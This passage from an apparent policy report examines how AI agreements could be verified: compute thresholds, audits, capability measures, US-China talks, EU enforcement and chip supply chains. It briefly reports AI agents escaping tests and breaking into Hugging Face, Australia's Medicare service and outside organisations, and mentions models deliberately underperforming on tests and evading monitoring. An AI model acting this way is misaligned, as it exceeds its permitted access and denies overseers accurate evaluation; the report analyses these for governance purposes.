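| Protected workload checks | Which code, data and models the chips used | The host state and the owner | Low if the technology works | Pilots; perhaps a few years from wide use |
| Whistleblowers | Any breach that staff know about | The state, for a formal programme | Low if reports stay narrow | Could start soon |

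### What outsiders can learn about research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult it is to check research, even when the company is willing. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might still have been unsure. A Chinese inspector would presumably get less access than METR did.

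Research would be easier to check if companies measured the computing power it uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing jobs, sort them by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An independent auditor would check them. In their example, an agreement to slow down cuts the share of computing power that goes to improving AI capabilities from 66% to 20%, and the company uses much of the difference to serve customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a shorter version with the same title, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

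A company that was trying to cheat could defeat the basic version of this audit. Dean and Larsen think additional checks could hold the error to around 6%. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported using 15% might be using 21%. An error of that size would weaken the slowdown but not make it useless.

Deciding which jobs count as capabilities research is a more basic problem. An experiment on controlling AI agents may also show how to make them more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that no definition can perfectly separate capabilities research from other work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss research that speeds up AI progress. The most robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research,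 but then the company could not move its chips to safety work or to serving customers.

Such an audit also reveals little about research that needs hardly any computing power. MIRI's proposed ban on research into better algorithms would therefore depend largely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, the least predictable methods in the table. This is a serious weakness, because better algorithms make breaches of the training limits harder to detect.

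### What better algorithms do to a fixed threshold

Suppose a training run takes 10²⁵ FLOP, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is roughly what an H100 achieves in practice. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one chip performs about 3.46 × 10¹⁹ operations a day:

10²⁵ ÷ (3.46 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 289,000 chip-days

A site with 1,000 chips would need 289 days to carry out a breach, which would give inspectors time to notice an unusual electricity bill or hear from an unhappy employee.

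If algorithms became six times as efficient in a year, the same result would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 48 days on the same chips. After a second year at that rate, it would take about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, or eight days. A sixfold yearly improvement is faster than the threefold improvement that Scher and colleagues assume but far slower than MIRI's highest estimate of 60-fold.

If the legal threshold is still 10²⁵ FLOP, the run no longer exceeds it. Developers can also use the full 10²⁵ to build something much more capable than the rule was meant to allow. To keep the same level of capability out of reach, the body would have to divide the threshold by six every year. After four years it would be below 10²² FLOP, where MIRI's draft treaty starts to require reports. Each reduction would bring more universities and small companies under inspection, and inspectors would have less time to catch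 each breach.

A halt might slow this decline by ruling out large experiments, but nobody knows by how much. A threshold therefore needs regular review and should fall unless members agree otherwise.

### Should the rule measure capability instead?

This problem became more pressing on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic published details about how it trains its models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed these models, including some that had advanced the frontier.

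Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It expects this to cover more of its own models, because it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. McCandlish also wants regulation to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

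Some people thought the disclosure would hurt any treaty based on chips. On LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for most of the proposed agreements in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest public models had taken about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and would still need 10²⁶ with this year's better methods. At the speeds in the example, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,000 chips almost eight years. If Nesov is right, a small secret site would still be far from the frontier, although the gap would close as algorithms improved.

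The companies disagree about what a better measure would be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data but sees problems with using loss as a limit.

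Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out Kaplan's figures, which show how much this matters. A higher score on the capability index is better.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
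| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Developers can also change the loss figure by adjusting how they train or test a model. A limit might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic prefers to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. It has also begun to publish some internal figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the share of research that AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

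Measures of a model's capabilities are closer to what governments care about than a count of the operations used to train it. But limits based on these measures would be hard to enforce between rivals. Testers need access to a model, so tests can't reveal a secret one, and by the time a model is tested it may already have the dangerous capability. A developer might also deliberately train a model to do badly on tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

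Chips therefore remain the best point of control, though the size of a single training run is becoming a poor target for regulation. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* found that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Much of that went on serving customers, an expense a secret project could avoid. But a company that has to run thousands of experiments to find better methods still needs many chips, even if its final training run is small. McCandlish himself says that computing power remains an important foundation of AI research.

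An agreement could use both kinds of measure. Inspectors would limit and audit the total computing power used for AI development, while capability tests on declared models would show when that limit was too high. The tests would help the body keep its rules up to date, which a fixed limit on computing operations cannot do, but they would do little to detect cheating.

### How certain, and how soon?

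Harack and colleagues consider a state that can perfectly monitor 80% of its rival's chips. If the rival has a million chips like those in the example, 200,000 would go unseen, and the state should be very worried. The table assumes that the rival can use all the unseen chips together, which would be difficult in practice.

| Share of chips covered | Chips not covered | Time for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Time for the same result a year later |
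|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200,000 | 1.4 days | 6 hours |
| 99% | 10,000 | 29 days | 5 days |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 289 days | 48 days |

An inspectorate is unlikely to account for 99.9% of whatever it monitors. In 1988 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, told senators that "absolute, 100 percent verification" did not exist, but he still defended a missile treaty with the Soviet Union because he thought its successive layers of checks were enough.

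Combining several detection methods would help with AI as well. If three independent methods each have a 50% chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. In the low-risk game, this would reduce the necessary penalty from 57 points to about 33. The methods may not be independent, though, because a government that hides a data centre will also try to silence the people who work there.

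Detection must also come early enough for someone to act. Nuclear inspectors consider break-out time, roughly how long a state would need to build a bomb once it decided to, and inspect often enough to leave time for a response. Developers would rather have outsiders check their work later, when its secrets are less valuable, while the other side wants to check it immediately. If the neutral data centre examined files after three months, it would find a 48-day training run about six weeks after the run had ended. By then the developer could have copied the model or used it to build the next one. If half of all detections came too late to matter, the chance of detecting a breach in time would be about 44% rather than 87.5%, and the penalty would have to rise again, to about 65.

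The standard for detection should therefore depend on the agreement. If four governments agree only to warn one another about incidents, they can tolerate considerable doubt about compliance. A pacing agreement requires more certainty, but a breach that gains a few months may still leave the others time to catch up or retaliate. If the agreement is to halt close to superintelligence, one undetected breach could be decisive, so the other members would need to be nearly certain of detecting it within days or weeks. They could accept less certainty if all of them believed that racing was very dangerous, as in the high-risk game.

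Governments can also gain time by setting the limit far below the level they consider dangerous. Suppose that level is 10²⁶ FLOP and the agreement forbids anything above 10²⁴. A secret site with 1,000 chips would break the rule after 29 days but need almost eight years to reach the dangerous level, which gives inspectors, satellites and whistleblowers many chances to find it. This is the best argument for the draft treaty's low limits. But the safety margin lasts only if research slows down too. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the eight years would shrink to about 80 days after two years of progress.

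## What the United States and China have accepted and refused

The United States and China have never agreed to any limit on AI that an inspector could check. By December 2026 they had put three specific commitments in writing: humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons, officials will hold a dialogue on AI, and an incident channel will let each government warn the other. American officials have described further agreements in speeches and interviews, but China has left these out of its published accounts.

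### From Lima to Washington

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the nuclear commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024. In their accounts of the meeting, both governments affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They did not define control or provide a way to check it. If an AI system wrongly reported an attack and a president launched missiles in response, a human would still have made the decision. Both governments also gave up little, since neither was known to want a computer to make that choice. The commitment is still the most specific one on military AI that both have published.

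The Trump administration raised AI with China through trade talks. On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out American controls on chip exports. China agreed to the proposal within a week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

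China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from both countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but issued no joint statement. Trade officials meet often, which helps to keep a dialogue going. But a tariff dispute could also interrupt it, and either side might try to trade a safety measure for a commercial concession.

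*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical texts from the end of the visit. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. But the Chinese government wrote AI where the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", although Trump said Xi seemed to like the new name. The White House text also said the next exchange would happen "by" November, while the Chinese text said "in" November.

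The difference in names is harmless for now because the American term covers all AI. It could cause trouble if the two countries ever negotiated a limit on superintelligence, because they would have no agreed term for what they were limiting.

The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw no major breakthrough in the visit but thought the new working groups could help prevent disputes from escalating.

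### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, mentions AI in one sentence, between online fraud and Taiwan. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

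That sentence records Xi's view and does not mention Trump's. The account does say elsewhere that "the two sides agreed" to write an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". The plan may eventually cover AI, but nothing in the account links the two.

Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). These statements are compatible, since two governments could agree on a few precautions without a global body, but the guardrails don't commit either government to anything until the two define them.

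The strongest claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent the next day. In a television interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

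These versions would have quite different effects. The first would cover a drone choosing a single target. Under the third, a commander could approve an operation and leave every later decision to machines. "Involved" is also weaker than the "control" promised in Lima, because a person who watches a screen and could intervene is arguably involved. Until both governments publish the same words, outsiders cannot tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he thinks he accepted any.

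| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over using nuclear weapons | Written, 2024 | Written, 2024 |
| Dialogue on AI | Written, September 2026; next exchange "by" November | Written, September 2026; next exchange "in" November |
| Incident channel | Written, September 2026 | Written, September 2026 |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent expects it | Absent from the September summary |
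| Humans involved in major military decisions | Bessent reports an agreement | Absent from the Shenzhen account |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump reports a shared interest | Absent from the Shenzhen account |
| Slower development | Trump opposes it | No commitment |

### Does the incident channel work?

It is unclear whether the dialogue's November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that the round was held. Officials may have met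 privately, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the round.

There is no public evidence that the channel is working either. The governments have not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what a country should do when it receives a warning. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

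An incident from June shows how that could happen. During an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Australia is an American ally, but its government did not hear about the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

If a model entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese engineers would trace the intrusion to American servers and probably suspect American spies. A quick message from Washington might prevent retaliation, but Washington would depend on the company to tell it what had happened. Beijing would also have to believe the message. A government caught hacking could easily blame a runaway model, so the warning would need evidence, such as records of what the model did, which American companies would not want to give to China.

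These problems are solvable. Officials could agree on a short list of incidents, such as a model entering another country's government network or copying itself outside its developer's control. They could name duty officers and send test messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even that. None of this requires either country to slow its AI development.

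### Washington's voluntary rules

Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the day he received Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, which prosecutes people after they have broken the law. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the post with Bessent's private offer of an alert system.

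Domestic policy then changed slightly when Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September. The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

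The Accord could help diplomacy modestly. Auditors might discover the incidents that Washington would need to report to Beijing, and common standards would give American negotiators something concrete to compare with Chinese practice. But because the Accord is voluntary, it gives China little assurance.

Washington's objection to international rules is partly about sovereignty and partly about the race with China. In June Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that if China won the race, "nothing else would matter" (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks later he proposed the alert system. These positions are consistent, since a country that is racing has good reason to avoid an accidental conflict. But an official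 who holds them will accept a system for sharing warnings much more readily than limits on AI.

The administration is divided over how to treat China. Bessent had said that the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick differed over chip restrictions, though he played down the differences after Shenzhen. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan for pacing as "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Some members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligence, and others want stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill.

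The companies disagree too. Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council in September for shared reporting of incidents, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the same meeting that the greater danger was a few companies and countries controlling AI. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company in July, his staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safety features blocked this use, so they used an open Chinese model instead. This complicates any agreement to restrict open models, because defenders could lose access to them too.

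### Beijing's support for human control

China is much more supportive of international governance than the United States. Xi launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 that called for human control of AI and for every country's equal right to develop it, though supporting human control in principle does not require a Chinese laboratory to do anything differently. A Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, and China has since founded WAICO. But Xi, like Trump, has rebuffed calls from the American technology industry to slow down, according to *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026), an Al Jazeera report.

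The Chinese government has more direct power over its companies than Washington has over American ones. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), companies that offer chatbots and similar services to the public must register many of them and pass a security assessment. The rules mostly concern political content and social stability. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) also discusses loss of control, but it is only guidance. Neither document caps training compute or prevents a company from building a more capable model. If Beijing agreed to a limit, it could probably impose it faster than Washington could, but outsiders would find it harder to check.

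Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in 2023, bring senior Chinese and Western researchers together to write joint statements. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University were among those who signed a list of red lines. They wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also wanted to rule out systems that seek power, help to design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own or consistently deceive their makers.

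Later that year in Venice, the participants asked states to prepare together for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that outsiders could verify, and for a body through which national safety authorities would share information about risks and agree on tests. The proposed body is close to what the four powers would need to coordinate.

The signatories included Xue Lan, who has chaired a Chinese government committee of experts on AI governance, so officials in Beijing have heard these ideas from people they trust. The statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on fairly precise limits. But they are poor evidence of what Xi would sign, because the scientists attended as individuals and the government has not adopted their red lines.

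China's interest in catching up also affects what it will accept. Roytburg reported that loosening American chip controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. China is also trying to rely less on American chips. Bessent said after Shenzhen that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy with a licence, because China was building its own, though he thought its chips were "probably many years behind". If Beijing expects to close the gap over five or ten years, it has reason to delay any binding limit until then. Waiting would look much more dangerous if it came to believe that American companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

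### Three disputes about technology

On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department again tightened its controls on American chips, with a rule that took effect on the day of the meeting. The rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting access abroad to Nvidia chips that they could not import.

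Bessent defends the controls on security grounds, saying an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks. Beijing has complained for years that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, made a similar complaint at the Security Council in September.

The rule could have a large effect. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would be a far greater slowdown than any American companies have accepted. To Beijing, it must look as though the United States already supports pacing, but only for China. Washington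 has not offered to lift the rule in exchange for Chinese restraint.

On 16 October, China proposed its own restrictions on exporting 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The restrictions could also be meant as leverage, and Americans may suspect that this is the main aim, since China responded to earlier American measures by restricting minerals.

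The draft exempts technology that developers have already published, and foreigners could still use restricted models through websites and apps, so many of China's best models would stay available abroad. Still, the draft gives Beijing some experience of deciding which AI technologies are too sensitive to export. An agreement against spreading dangerous models would need officials in both countries who could make such decisions.

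**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended it as standard practice, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

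Reuters also quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the American official is right, the usual argument against slowing down, that China would take the lead, becomes weaker. Chinese companies that depend on American models for much of their progress would also slow down if those models improved more slowly, and would struggle to get ahead. If the Chinese account is right, China could advance more easily on its own, and Washington would have a greater need for an agreement with Beijing. American officials who say both that China is advancing by copying and that it would overtake a slower United States ought to explain how China could overtake the models it copies.

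The accusations may damage trust more than the chip controls do. A licence requirement is public, so the other side can plan for it. Distillation happens through ordinary customer accounts, sometimes fake ones, so American companies will be wary of giving Chinese testers any access to their models. Even the modest exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects would have to avoid revealing how to extract a model's abilities.

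### Arms control or business as usual?

Supporters of the talks can point to the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit strategic missiles in 1972. Officials who learn to exchange warnings may later be able to negotiate limits. Trump and Xi have also met unusually often, with a fourth meeting of the year expected in Miami in mid-December, and they could quickly settle questions that their officials would argue about for years. In that case, the vague wording of 2026 would be normal for an early stage.

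On a sceptical reading, the talks make it easier for both countries to carry on developing AI, because each leader can tell a worried public that he is discussing safety with his rival while his companies train stronger models. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. Bessent said the two countries' interests "will not always coincide". The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge.

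The Cold War example supports the sceptics as well. In the nine years between the hotline and the first missile agreement, the Soviet nuclear arsenal roughly tripled. A communication channel can reduce the risk of misunderstanding while the race that causes the risk continues. If the forecasters who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 are right, a nine-year wait for an agreement on AI would be far too long.

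The two interpretations lead to different expectations for 2027:

| Subject | If the talks are a first step | If they let both sides continue unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials meet on announced dates, even during a trade dispute | Officials meet only around summits and trade talks, or stop meeting |
| Incident channel | Both sides name contacts, agree on what to report and test the line | The rules stay unpublished and governments learn of incidents from the press |
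| Military AI | Both governments publish the same sentence on human involvement | Only American officials mention an agreement |
| Testing | Government experts compare methods on harmless tasks | Leaders praise "best practices" |
| Limits | Negotiators begin with a narrow ban, such as AI-made biological weapons | Neither side proposes a limit |
| Chips | Washington offers some relief in return for safety commitments | Both countries tighten their export controls |

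The sceptical interpretation fits the record better so far. Both leaders have rejected a slowdown, the November round passed without any public result, and the United States tightened its chip controls on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. But the channel was only ten weeks old in early December, and neither government has repudiated it. Trump and Xi have yet to settle the future of their trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapsed and AI officials kept meeting, that would be good evidence that the dialogue had a purpose apart from the truce. It would be even better evidence if one government used the channel to warn the other about an incident before journalists discovered it.

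## What Europe and Japan could contribute

Neither Europe nor Japan takes part in the AI dialogue between the United States and China, and neither trains many frontier models. But American developers want to sell to people in Europe and Japan, and nobody can make the most advanced chips without Dutch and Japanese suppliers. The British government also has more experience testing frontier models than most governments.

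### What the EU asks of the most capable models

The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. This threshold should cover some frontier models that a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss. The European Commission can also classify a model as posing a systemic risk based on the model's capabilities, even if its training took less computing power.

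The developer of such a model has four main duties beyond telling the Commission about it:

- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess systemic risks and reduce them;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks the Act covers. Most of the developers concerned have signed a Code of Practice that spells out their duties under the Act. The Code gives a company two days to report an incident that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious security breach, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. A channel for governments to report incidents to each other would have to be faster, but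 it could use the EU's definitions.

The Act doesn't prohibit any level of capability or require a licence to start a training run. It can make frontier developers more careful, but it was not written to slow them down.

### The first test of the Commission's powers

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, which it might accept in order to win a race to superintelligence. Losing the EU market would hurt the company more,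 but it could still use the model for its own research in California.

The AI Office is small for this job. It had more than 140 staff earlier this year, with just over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts helps the office. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Few official bodies have met specifically to discuss those subjects.

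The office's first big case concerns the summer's escapes, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office has asked developers whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of, who outside the company evaluates the models, and how the developers monitor the models' use.

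Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission may not have the legal power to punish either company, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. Automated AI research takes place inside a laboratory, before the resulting model goes on the market, so a broad research exemption would leave the most dangerous stage outside the law. The Act also exempts military and national security uses.

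Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, says existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That is hard to accept until the dispute over research is settled. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) points out that companies often don't release their most capable models, and wants Canada and the EU to jointly demand to see them.

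### Britain's testers

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but in 2023 its government founded the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. By the end of 2025 its staff had tested more than 30 models and found ways around the protections against misuse in every system they examined. Developers give the institute access voluntarily, sometimes before a release, and it cannot stop them from releasing a model that does badly in testing.

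An agreement to share staff and results would help both Britain and the EU, since Britain has the expertise but lacks the legal authority, while the EU has the authority but is still recruiting. Britain's institute could also train inspectors for a coordination body, which would otherwise have to hire them from the companies they would inspect. China might object that Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners, so the body would need Chinese testers as well.

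Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should help to bring together the middle powers, states with some influence over AI but no hope of matching the United States or China. Britain has done something similar before. Its Bletchley Park summit is still the only AI summit at which the United States, China, Europe and Japan all signed a warning of catastrophic harm.

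### Japan's voluntary approach

Japan's AI law of May 2025 is mainly meant to promote AI. It lets the government investigate harmful uses and advise companies, and it directs companies to cooperate, but it sets no fines. It also requires a national plan, which the government adopted that December and began to revise about six months later because AI was advancing so fast. The draft revision promises closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. It stresses the dangers of cyberattacks and disinformation, which are far less severe than extinction.

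Japan's AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a government technology agency. It publishes guides to testing AI systems and works with its foreign counterparts but, like the British institute, it has no power over developers.

Japan's main diplomatic achievement on AI is the Hiroshima Process, which it started as chair of the G7 in 2023. The G7 agreed on a voluntary 11-point code of conduct under which developers test advanced models, report incidents and protect their systems. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, opened a reporting system for the code. Companies fill in a standard questionnaire about how they find and manage risks, and the OECD publishes their answers. The first 20 organisations to reply included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NTT and SoftBank, but no Chinese frontier developers.

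The OECD does not check whether the answers are true, so the system cannot replace inspections. But it gets competing companies to answer the same questions in public, and a coordination body could start from that questionnaire instead of writing its own. More than 50 countries support the process through a "Friends Group", though China is not one of them. These countries want different things from the process. For example, the Norwegian government's *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*, a contribution to one discussion, discusses AI-enabled fraud at length.

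### The chip supply chain, link by link

Rules and questionnaires depend on developers' cooperation, but a missing machine can stop a chip factory. The factory prints a chip's circuits on a wafer of very pure silicon. A coating machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over the wafer. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the coated wafer, and the coating machine develops the image much as a photographer develops film. The factory repeats these steps dozens of times. Another company later mounts the finished chip on a base that contains thin layers of insulating film.

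Dutch or Japanese companies lead at each of these stages. The shares below are rough industry estimates from the mid-2020s, and the timings assume that factories hold a few months' stock.

| Link | Main suppliers | Share of the world market | How soon a cut-off would bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML, Netherlands | 100% | A year or more for new machines; months for parts and repairs |
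| Coating and developing machines | Tokyo Electron, Japan | About 90% | A year or more for new machines; months for parts and repairs |
| Photoresist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, Japan | About 90% for Japanese firms | Months, because it spoils in storage |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco, Japan | About half | Months, but other suppliers could fill part of the gap |
| Insulating film for chip packages | Ajinomoto, Japan | Over 90% for advanced processors | Months |

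Japan's position is probably stronger than the Netherlands' in a short crisis. A factory that already has ASML's machines can keep running them for some time, but it uses up photoresist every day.

The Dutch and Japanese governments already have the legal power to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's advanced machines and has never let the company ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. The EU runs its members' trade policy but cannot grant or refuse these licences. Japan has required export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, with easier rules for friendly countries, and could extend the list to more materials. Britain has no similar bottleneck in manufacturing, but it has some legal authority over Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm, which are British companies with foreign owners.

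These laws were designed for use against rivals. To put pressure on the United States, the Netherlands would have to start by restricting sales of ASML's machines, mainly to Taiwan, where TSMC uses them to make chips for Nvidia. A minister would need to explain to a court why selling to a friendly democracy threatened public security. Existential risk might well be a good enough reason, but no court has had to decide that.

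### What a cut-off would achieve, and what it would cost

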